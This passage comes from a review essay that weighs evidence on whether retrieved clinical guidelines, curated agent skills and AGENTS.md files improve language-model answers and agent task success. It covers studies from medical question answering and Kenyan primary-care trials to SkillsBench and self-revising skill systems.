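Most of the loss happened during retrieval, before the models wrote anything. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant. The models then cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, and some of the irrelevant material ended up in their answers. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its reply. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a study it cited had used that dose, although the study didn't examine safety.

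GPT-4o fell from 68% to 62%, a difference of 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. The result is good evidence that the search didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

The results on missing information suggest how searching could make answers worse. When the search found a required fact and the model cited the passage, GPT-4o covered that fact 66.8% of the time, compared with 63.7% when answering from memory. Llama's coverage rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. When the search didn't find the fact, coverage fell from 58.1% to 56.4% for GPT-4o and from 46.7% to 39.4% for Llama. Llama was evidently leaving out facts it would have mentioned without the search. Models tend to write about what is in the passages they are given, so an incomplete guideline repository may also make an answer less complete than it would have been without one.

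### Better searches and filters

Kim and colleagues tried a remedy for each weakness. To improve the search, the model first answered from memory, and the system searched for passages similar to that answer instead of the question. To remove irrelevant passages, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the experts' judgements of 3,200 pairs of questions and passages, then used it as a filter. They tested both on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks:

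| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary search | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| With filter only | 57.8% | 67.0% |
| With better search only | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| With both | 60.5% | 68.6% |

The better search helped more than the filter, especially for the larger model. However, a wrong first answer leads the search to the wrong passages. In one case, the model's first answer for a child's diagnosis was parvovirus, so the search found passages about parvovirus and none about ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

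The filter provides one of the few direct measurements of what expert judgement adds. Training on the experts' labels raised Llama's F1 score for recognizing relevant passages from 0.521 to 0.623. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.442 without that training. Some of Llama's gain comes from learning these experts' particular idea of relevance, since they also supplied the answer key.

Neither remedy was enough for the strongest models. The team also used 1,278 published clinical cases from the JAMA medical journals:

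| Model | Benchmarks: memory | Ordinary search | Both remedies | Cases: memory | Ordinary search | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% | 85.4% | 80.4% | 84.4% |

On the clinical cases, ordinary search raised GPT-5.4's error rate from 14.6% to 19.6%. With both remedies, the model did about as well as it did from memory. Of the nine models tested on the benchmarks, six did worse with ordinary search than from memory, and the two best did slightly worse even with both remedies.

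This pattern fits the formula for gains, because a strong model makes few errors that guidelines could correct and gives many right answers that they could change to wrong ones. Guidelines may still help strong models with material they haven't learned, such as a hospital's own protocol or last month's guideline. Kim and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely include such material. Exam questions and published cases mostly test established knowledge, which strong models have already learned.

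Kim and colleagues also tested a smaller, more authoritative collection containing only textbooks, the clinical reference work and guidelines. With it, the Llama models were less accurate on the clinical cases than they were without retrieval. That collection still covered all of medicine, whereas the oral-cancer system searched a single guideline and was tested on questions about it. This probably explains most of the difference between the two studies' results. A developer can also limit the search to one guideline by selecting the right one first, but users' questions won't always be about what it covers.

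### Knowledge questions, cases and failed searches

Professionals often need advice about a particular patient rather than about the guideline itself. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) wrote 130 questions from 13 US neurology guidelines, half asking for a fact and half describing a case. GPT-4o answered each question four times, and two neurologists rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Its answers were correct 60% of the time without reference documents and 87% with access to the same 13 guidelines. Wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%.

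With the guidelines, GPT-4o got 92% of the factual questions right but 82% of the cases. Most models without the guidelines did about equally well on both. Masanneck and colleagues suggest that a case shares fewer words with the relevant passage, so the search is more likely to miss it. A model may also find the recommendation but fail to connect it with the patient. Tan and colleagues saw a similar gap in conversations, where models identified recommendations far more often than they applied them.

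Even with the guidelines, 14% of GPT-4o's answers had at least one reference that was partly or wholly invented, down from 42% without them. The neurologists also recorded more dangerous errors, including a minimum body temperature of 32°C for diagnosing brain death, when the guideline requires 36°C. A version of Llama 3.1 that searched the web was correct 67% of the time, but the researchers did not test it without the search, so it is unclear how much the web contributed.

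In a similar test, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, wrote 85 questions on two German guidelines for stroke and narrowed neck arteries. GPT-4o-mini got 20.0% right from memory and 57.6% with retrieved passages. Three other models with the same passages got between 56.6% and 70.6%. The four models with passages gave 50 wrong answers in total. Vach and colleagues traced 40 of them to the search for passages, eight to the model's reasoning and two to badly phrased questions.

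Some of the failed searches returned passages about the wrong treatment, such as a stent instead of surgery for a narrowed artery. Others returned tables that became unreadable when software converted the guideline to text. In a separate check, the embeddings used in the main test found the right passage in the top five results for 74.7% of questions, compared with 82.0% for word matching with BM25. On the English NICE guidelines, by contrast, embeddings did far better than word matching. A team should therefore compare search methods on its own documents, and check that its tables are still readable after conversion, before paying for a better model.

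### Comparing a tool with people or products

Some studies compare grounded tools with professionals. For *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, Tung, Le and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 fictional cases in which a doctor has to decide whether and when to order a blood test for prostate cancer. Their tool followed European or American guidelines in 95.5% of answers. Five junior clinicians did so in 62.3% of answers from memory and 74.1% when they could look things up.

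The gap is large, but it doesn't measure the value of the guidelines, because the team never ran the model without them. The tool also used fixed rules to estimate life expectancy and rule out screening for some patients before any search. Where the two guidelines disagreed, the tool gave both recommendations, while the clinicians usually picked one.

The open-book condition was also a weak comparison. The clinicians spent an average of 28 seconds per case, only five more than when they answered from memory, so they can hardly have read much of the two guidelines, which run to 239 and 47 pages. Junior doctors may well do the same in a busy clinic, and if so, the tool's main advantage is that it always checks the guidelines.

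The tool got the same two cases wrong in all five runs, so repeating the run could not have revealed either error. In one case, a fixed age limit ruled out screening for a 72-year-old with strong risk factors. In the other, the tool called a reading of 2.8 "moderately elevated" although a retrieved passage gave 3.0 as the usual threshold.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) also tested commercial legal research tools, putting about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search case law before answering. The products gave false information, or cited a source that did not support their claim, in 17% to 33% of answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a search. Some questions deliberately contained a mistake. When asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalized same-sex marriage in the US, one product accepted the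 false premise, although she had voted with the majority. The products did not necessarily run on GPT-4, so the difference mixes the effect of the search with that of the model, as in the first oral-cancer comparison.

In a newer experiment, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a search-based legal tool, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Both tools made the students' work better and faster on most tasks. Students with o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those with the search-based tool handed in about as much of it as students without AI. This is encouraging for grounding, though again the two tools differed in more than their access to sources.

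### From answers to patients in Nairobi

Better answers are useful only if professionals act on them. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied this in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's record as the clinician types. It shows a green tick if all seems well, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

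Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The two groups had about 39,600 visits between them over 11 weeks. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of those visits. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind:

| Type of error | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
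|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

These are relative reductions. Penda would need to use the tool in 13.9 visits to prevent one treatment error, which implies that the rate fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. An error rate of 57% seems very high, and two physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa was 0.22 for treatment). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A more serious concern is that the physicians judged the written record. If AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, their care would look better even where it hadn't changed. The largest improvement was in recording the patient's history, which fits this explanation.

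The study tested the whole tool, not just the guidelines. The tool's instructions to GPT-4o include a summary of Kenyan guidelines, details of Penda's clinics, and examples of when to use each alert color. Penda also coached its clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. In the first month, before the coaching and while engineers were still fixing slow responses, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, and the confidence interval included zero. The coaching, feedback and technical fixes probably contributed more to the later improvement than the guidelines did.

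Penda could measure the guidelines' own contribution fairly easily by running AI Consult twice on the same records, with and without the guideline summary. Comparing the two runs would show which alerts depend on the guidelines, and physicians could then judge whether those alerts were right. AI Consult can run in the background and record alerts without showing them to anyone, which is how Penda monitored the clinicians who didn't have access to it.

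The next trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients for two weeks to find out whether they did better with AI Consult. It enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which patients had a treatment failure, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or receiving the wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

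The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so an effect that big is unlikely, though a small benefit remains possible. As in the first study, the physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records as better. But the groups did not clearly differ in whether patients received the right antibiotics or in how clinicians managed high blood pressure.

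One reason may be that clinicians often didn't take the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 completely, 573 in part and 232 not at all. Unlike the first study, the trial introduced no incentives to use the tool.

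## Effects on multi-step tasks

A clinician in Nairobi could read a red alert and decide to ignore it, but an agent working alone has to make such decisions itself. It must open the relevant guideline, apply it over dozens of steps and notice when it doesn't fit. Multi-step tasks are harder than answering questions but easier to score fairly, because the agent produces a spreadsheet or a program that an automatic test can check. The result then doesn't depend on graders who can guess which answers used the guidelines.

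### How SkillsBench tests skills

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without a set of curated skills. They estimate that a specialist would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and longer for another 28. Each task has its own data, a reference solution and a pass-or-fail test program, and the agent sees neither the solution nor the test. The team ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs.

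A skill that contained the answer to its task would invalidate the comparison. Contributors therefore had to use skills from public collections or earlier professional work. An automated check also rejected skills that shared file names, unexplained numbers, commands or expected results with the solution. The task instructions never specify which skills to use, so the agent has to find and open them itself.

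The team accepted only 87 of 400 submissions, using criteria that favored tasks on which skills help. Reviewers tried the tasks with and without skills and rejected those where the skills made no measurable difference. The skills also ranked in the top quarter of those publicly available, by the team's own quality score. The results therefore measure how much good skills help on tasks suited to them. An average skill would probably help less on an average task.

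### How much curated skills helped

Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points, and all 18 combinations improved. These are six of them:

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
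| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 | 12.1% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 | 25.5% |

Normalized gain is the net share of failures that the skills removed, the same measure as the share of errors removed in the cardiology test:

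g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without).

GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 46.8% of its runs without skills, so it could gain at most 53.2 points. With skills it gained 19.7 points, a normalized gain of 37.0%. GLM 5.1 gained six points more, but it also failed more runs without skills, so its normalized gain is almost the same.

The weakest model here, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained least, although the weakest model in the cardiology test gained most from guidelines. This is probably because a multiple-choice question only requires a model to find the relevant passage, while a skill requires it to carry out a long procedure.

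The benefit of skills also depended on the harness. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well in Claude Code and OpenHands, but skills helped it much more in Claude Code. A gain measured in one harness is therefore a poor predictor of the gain in another.

### Which tasks benefited

| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
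| Media production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Natural science and mathematics started at similar levels, so room for improvement doesn't explain why science gained three times as much. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialized procedures that are rare in models' training text. With only 5 to 16 tasks per field, one or two unusual tasks could also account for some of the differences.

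A flood-risk task fits their explanation well. Agents had to analyse river measurements and identify stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they tried simple thresholds or fitted unsuitable statistical distributions, and 1.9% of runs passed. The skill named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose, the Log-Pearson Type III, and showed how to fit it in code. With the skill, 68.5% of runs passed. The models may well have learned about this distribution in training, but they didn't apply it to this task without the skill.

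Short skills did better than long ones:

| Length of the skill text | Tasks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| Exhaustive | 5 | 0.7 |

The result in the last row is striking, but it comes from five tasks. Nobody tested short and long skills on the same task, so the tasks with exhaustive skills may be ones where skills of any length would have failed. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points and those with four or more gained 10.1, but tasks that need four or more skills may also differ in other ways. Trimming a skill is still sensible, since a shorter one uses fewer tokens and is easier for an expert to check.

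### When skills made results worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills. Li and colleagues compared transcripts of runs with and without the skills and found three patterns:

- **Too heavy a method.** The skill recommended a rigorous but laborious procedure when a simpler one would have produced a valid answer. This happened on a task about adaptive cruise control.
- **A better approach displaced.** The agent had a good strategy of its own and dropped it for the skill's generic recipe, as on a task about scheduling exams.
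- **A tool the agent couldn't fix.** The skill required a particular framework, and the agent got stuck when the framework failed.

All three come from skills that present one correct method without explaining when it applies or what to do if it fails. Extraction also tends to lose these conditions and exceptions.

The evidence of harm is weaker than the number of tasks suggests. Each task had 54 runs per condition (18 combinations, three runs each), so the largest drop, 7.4 points, is a difference of only four runs. Differences that small could easily arise by chance. But an average over 18 combinations can also hide serious harm to one of them. Cheng and colleagues found that skills helped some agents and hurt others on more than a third of the tasks they tested.

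### The missing comparison

Agents in the control condition received no extra text, as in the chart-generation test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could come from having more text in the context window, regardless of its content. They call for a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

That control is worth running, but irrelevant text is unlikely to explain the biggest gains, since no amount of it would lead an agent to the Log-Pearson distribution. Relevant text that no expert has selected or condensed, such as a page from the Geological Survey's manual, might produce the same gains, and that possibility is harder to rule out. Li and colleagues also list a comparison with such text as future work.

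Some of the gain also comes from things a written guideline wouldn't contain. On one task, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4% with a skill that included a ready-made script. Other successful skills specified the exact file format that the test program checks. An agent whose analysis is sound can still fail such a test by using the wrong format, so part of the improvement may come from better formatting. Running the same skills without their scripts would show how much the written instructions contribute.

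### Skills that agents write once

Experts are expensive, so it matters whether an agent could write the skills itself. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their combinations. One agent read the task and wrote skills for it using Anthropic's skill for writing skills, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
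|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with self-written skills than with none. The transcripts only partly support bad advice in the skills as the explanation. In 10 of 12 audited runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never mentioned the skills. If it didn't read them, something else must have lowered those scores. In Claude Code, the two stages shared one run, and on at least one task, writing the skills used up the run before the second agent had produced anything.

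In the one clear case of a confident error, a self-written skill for a task about a 3D scan stated that the coordinates were in millimetres, and the agent that followed it reported a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against this exact assumption. But the team later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so even this example is ambiguous. The experiment shows that this way of producing skills failed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether models can write good ones.

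### Skills that agents revise

Two newer systems let an agent test its skills and revise them. In *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four agents attempted a practice version of each task with different strategies. Another agent compared the successes with the failures and wrote a skill. In a second round, new agents used that skill, and the agent that wrote it corrected it wherever it had misled them or left something out. A separate agent checked each version for details copied from the practice task.

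With Claude Opus 4.6 on 83 SkillsBench tasks, the pass rate was 29.9% without skills and 43.6% with curated ones. With SkillEvolver, it reached 48.2% after the first round and 56.9% after the second. Anthropic's skill-writing skill, adapted to run without a person, had the same practice material and also revised its drafts, but it reached only 33.9%. The difference seems to come from the kind of feedback, since the adapted version relied on language models to grade its trial runs, while SkillEvolver used the task's own tests.

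Some repairs were simple. On a household planning task, the first skill had correct instructions, but its description didn't prompt agents to open it, and every run failed. Rewriting only the description raised the pass rate to 100%.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, gave the revising agent more control. It repeats these steps, with a limit of four revised versions per task:

1. Run the current skill on practice tasks and read the transcripts and test results.
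2. Work out why the failures happened.
3. Write one or two revised versions, each with a prediction of what it will fix.
4. Score the revisions and have an independent agent review them.
5. Choose a version to continue from, or stop.

These steps are themselves written as a skill, so the agent can revise its own method of revising. All the results below use GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, in the Codex harness:

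| Source of the skills | Pass rate on 83 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written once by the agent | 42.9% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ without revising its own method | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

The same model therefore did slightly worse with skills it wrote once and much better with skills it revised against test results. This explains most of the apparent conflict with SkillsBench, because an agent writing from memory cannot discover that its advice is wrong, while an agent that runs the skill and sees a test fail can look for the cause.

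### What the agents could practise on

The test tasks were held out, but the practice tasks were very similar to them and of the same types. Zhang and colleagues made a practice version of each task with different data and file names, and sometimes a different subject, but kept its structure and output format. Tao and colleagues used the same dataset, and their revising agent could also read the practice tasks' test programs and reference solutions.

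The 60.7% is also uncertain because Tao and colleagues chose between revisions by their scores on a "validation set" without explaining how it relates to the test tasks. As Zhang and colleagues describe the dataset, each task has only a practice version and a held-out version. If Skill∞ used the held-out version to choose between revisions, its final score is too high.

Practising on a single case can also teach the wrong rule. In one of SkillEvolver's practice tasks, the agent filled in a medical intake form and learned to leave a field empty if the instructions didn't mention it. The test task was a California small claims court form on which some boxes must be filled in with "no" by default. Agents without a skill passed all four runs on this type of task, while agents with the resulting skill failed all five. The second round of revision reinforced the rule because it used the same medical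 form.

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, measured this effect on workplace tasks. A skill for handling PDF files improved results by 11.7 points after revision on project managers' tasks and by 6.2 points after revision on data scientists' tasks. When the researchers swapped the two versions, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. They also compared five systems that revise skills, one of which scored 14.9 points higher on its training tasks but 2.7 points lower on new ones after learning from one run per task. A repository needs guidelines that work on new cases, so gains on tasks nearly identical to the training tasks are only weak evidence that it will help.

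### Whether people have to write the guidance

The comparison between Skill∞ and the human-curated skills looks different field by field:

| Field | Tasks | No skill | Human-curated | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Media production | 9 | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
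| Office work | 14 | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance | 9 | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |

Five mathematics tasks account for most of Skill∞'s 4.3-point lead, which would be about 1.3 points without them. Skill∞ also led by 5.3 points with another model and by 3.6 in another harness, so the overall advantage is probably real on these tasks. But human-curated skills were well ahead in science, finance and cybersecurity, and Skill∞ did no better than no skill in finance and cybersecurity.

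SkillEvolver's results are similarly mixed. In its own test, it beat the curated skills on 24 tasks, tied on 38 and lost on 21. Zhang and colleagues report that the human-written skills typically won on tasks with a highly specialized convention or notation. This makes sense, because trial and error can reveal that a program crashes, but an agent often has to be told about a convention. When Tao and colleagues ran SkillEvolver with GPT-6 Luna, its overall lead over the curated skills disappeared.

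The comparison also favoured the revising agents, which practised on near-copies of the test tasks, while the human authors had written their skills for a whole class of problems. A fairer comparison would let experts revise their skills using the same transcripts and test results. Neither team tried this, or had experts edit the skills the agents wrote, which might work best.

The process also still relied on human expertise, because someone had to write the tests and reference solutions used to show the agent its errors. Tao and colleagues note that their method only works where software can score the result reliably. For a flood analysis or a faulty program, this method may be cheaper than asking an expert to write the guidance, as SkillEvolver cost an average of $3.92 per task. But no test program can decide whether a chart suits its audience or whether a patient should see a specialist,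 so people still need to write, or at least judge, guidelines on such matters.

When neither human nor machine writers get feedback, the results vary. Belikova and colleagues gave 13 models either handcrafted skills adapted from public sources or broader skills written by a language model. On data science tasks, 11 of the 13 did better with the machine-written skills. The models answered in a single step without tools, so the result provides little evidence about longer tasks, but it suggests that human authorship alone does not make a skill better.

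### Standing instructions for coding agents

Curated skills for a particular task are a favorable case. Voria and colleagues studied standing instruction files, often called AGENTS.md, which instead describe a whole project and its conventions. They measured whether agents obey the files, but not whether obeying them leads to better code.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran that test with four coding agents. They used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written an instruction file. Each agent attempted the tasks with no instruction file, with one written by a model and, for the lesser-known projects, with the developers' own.

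| Comparison | Change in success rate (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written file or none, well-known projects | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Machine-written file or none, lesser-known projects | −2 | 0.37 |
| Developers' file or none, lesser-known projects | +2.4 | 0.21 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The machine-written files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on the first set of tasks and 23% on the second, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. The agents weren't ignoring the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. But the project overviews that most files contained didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

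Agents did better with the developers' files than with the machine-written ones (p = 0.038). This is one of the few direct comparisons of human-written and model-written guidance on real projects. The evidence is modest, though, because the result comes from one of several comparisons and each agent attempted each task only once.

The study measured success by whether the code passed its tests. A file that tells agents to follow a naming convention or avoid a certain library may work as intended without affecting that score. The task descriptions were also unusually complete because a model had rewritten them to include precise specifications, so the file had less to add. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting such files to requirements that an agent couldn't find in the project, and this advice seems right for guidelines in general.

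### A second test with two agents

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied how the instructions reached the agent. The study used 17 tasks from three Python projects and 288 scored runs:

| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages that the agent can open | 55.6% | 52.9% |

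The study again found no detectable effect, but it was too small to detect anything except a very large one. By Khatri's calculation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points. Most tasks were also so easy or so hard for a given agent that it passed or failed every time, whatever the instructions. The tasks in between were often different for the two agents, so a set of tasks chosen to be of medium difficulty for one agent may be uninformative for another.

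Khatri examined the near misses, where the agent's code failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill in building the feature, not knowledge about the project. In one case, the program needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. This looks like a design error, but a guideline to renew the token before it expires would probably have helped. The project's file covered general conventions and didn't include one. Khatri leaves open whether guidance written for a particular kind of task would do better. Results from SkillsBench, where such skills added 11.6 points in software engineering, suggest that it would.

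One instruction did seem to change how an agent worked. One project's file included a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. The result covers only a handful of tasks and could be chance, but a real effect is plausible because an agent can't tell how slow the tests are until it has run them.

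### A null result in cybersecurity

Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, reanalyzed 180 runs of an agent on 15 cybersecurity exercises. The original study had varied how much written guidance the agent received, with 45 runs at each level:

| Guidance | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35 (77.8%) |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 37 (82.2%) |
| Curated procedures | 38 (84.4%) |
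| Everything combined | 39 (86.7%) |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.71). The 95% confidence interval for the combined guidance runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, so it includes both no effect and the average gain in SkillsBench.

Chacko and colleagues suggest that skills matter less when an agent's tools give it precise and immediate feedback, because the agent can correct its own mistakes and a written procedure adds little. They acknowledge another explanation, since an agent that already succeeds in 78% of runs has little room to improve.

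Normalized gain, the share of failures that guidance removes, supports the second explanation. The agent failed ten times without guidance and seven times with curated procedures, a 30% reduction that slightly exceeds the SkillsBench average of 25.5%. Skills may have worked about as well here as elsewhere, in a study with too few failures to show it. On the cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench, agents started at 29.5% and gained 18.9 points.

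Chacko and colleagues propose using harder exercises to test their explanation that feedback makes skills redundant. Agents would attempt the same tasks with structured tool results and with raw output, each with and without skills. If the explanation is right, skills should help more when the agent has only the raw output.

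## Outdated, conflicting and missing guidance

Most of the experiments so far gave agents sound, current guidance. A real repository also contains errors, and an agent that follows it faithfully repeats them. If an editor misplaces the decimal point in a drug dose, the agent passes on the wrong dose and cites the entry, which makes the dose look verified.

The model could reject an incorrect dose, since it learned a good deal about drug doses in training. Several recent experiments have tested how often such knowledge keeps a model from following an incorrect text.

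### How models respond to a wrong passage

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Each of its 920 document pairs contains one document that gives the answer supported by scientific evidence and one that gives the opposite answer. Models answered from memory, with one document from a pair, and with both.

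| Model | From memory | Right document | Wrong document | Both, right one first | Both, wrong one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

With only two possible answers, these scores imply that GPT-4o followed the document 97.5% of the time when the document was right and 35.5% when it was wrong. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures are 95.5% and 57.7%. Models that repeated a wrong answer from the document were following the prompt's instruction to answer from it. Grounding depends on the same instruction. The scores from memory are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "no" would have scored 73.5%.

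Other tests found less resistance. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied passage at least 94% of the time, however sure they had been of their own answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested whether prompting three small models to decline would protect them from misleading passages. When they answered anyway, they repeated the passage's wrong answer 59.6% of the time, gave a different wrong answer 36.2% of the time and were right 4.3% of the time.

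The documents in *HealthContradict* average 2,347 words and cover familiar topics, which may explain why they swayed models less. A guideline entry is short, clear and official-looking, so an agent is probably more likely to follow a wrong entry than GPT-4o was to follow a wrong document.

A model's own knowledge can also interfere when the text is right. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse when a passage contradicted what they had learned, even though they were instructed to rely only on the passage. So a hospital whose protocol departs from usual practice for a good reason can't assume that an agent will follow it.

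### When an entry has been superseded

An outdated entry looks the same to an agent as a current one, because an expert approved it, its citation is genuine, and its text is the same as when it was correct.

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, use the example of a 2025 change in US advice on mildly raised blood pressure. Doctors used to start medication if the patient's 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 10%, and the new threshold is 7.5%. For a 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4%, the old guideline recommends only lifestyle changes, while the new one adds medication. An agent with the old entry would leave him without medication and cite a real but outdated guideline in support.

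One study generated 630 cases from advice that had changed between two editions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. Seven Gemini models answering from memory followed the current advice in an average of 70.9% of cases. Access to web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and access to the revised edition raised it by 15.0. Every model scored much lower with the older edition than from memory. Gemini models also wrote the cases and graded the answers, and physicians had checked the grading only on a different set of cases.

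What models learn in training is often out of date too. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 721 multiple-choice questions about real differences between older and newer versions of clinical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1%. Models did gradually worse on more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at their training cutoff, perhaps because new guidelines appear in fewer texts than established ones. A model's cutoff is therefore a poor predictor of which version it will follow. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, GPT-4 mostly followed the World Health Organization's 2015 advice on hepatitis B until the researchers gave it the latest guideline.

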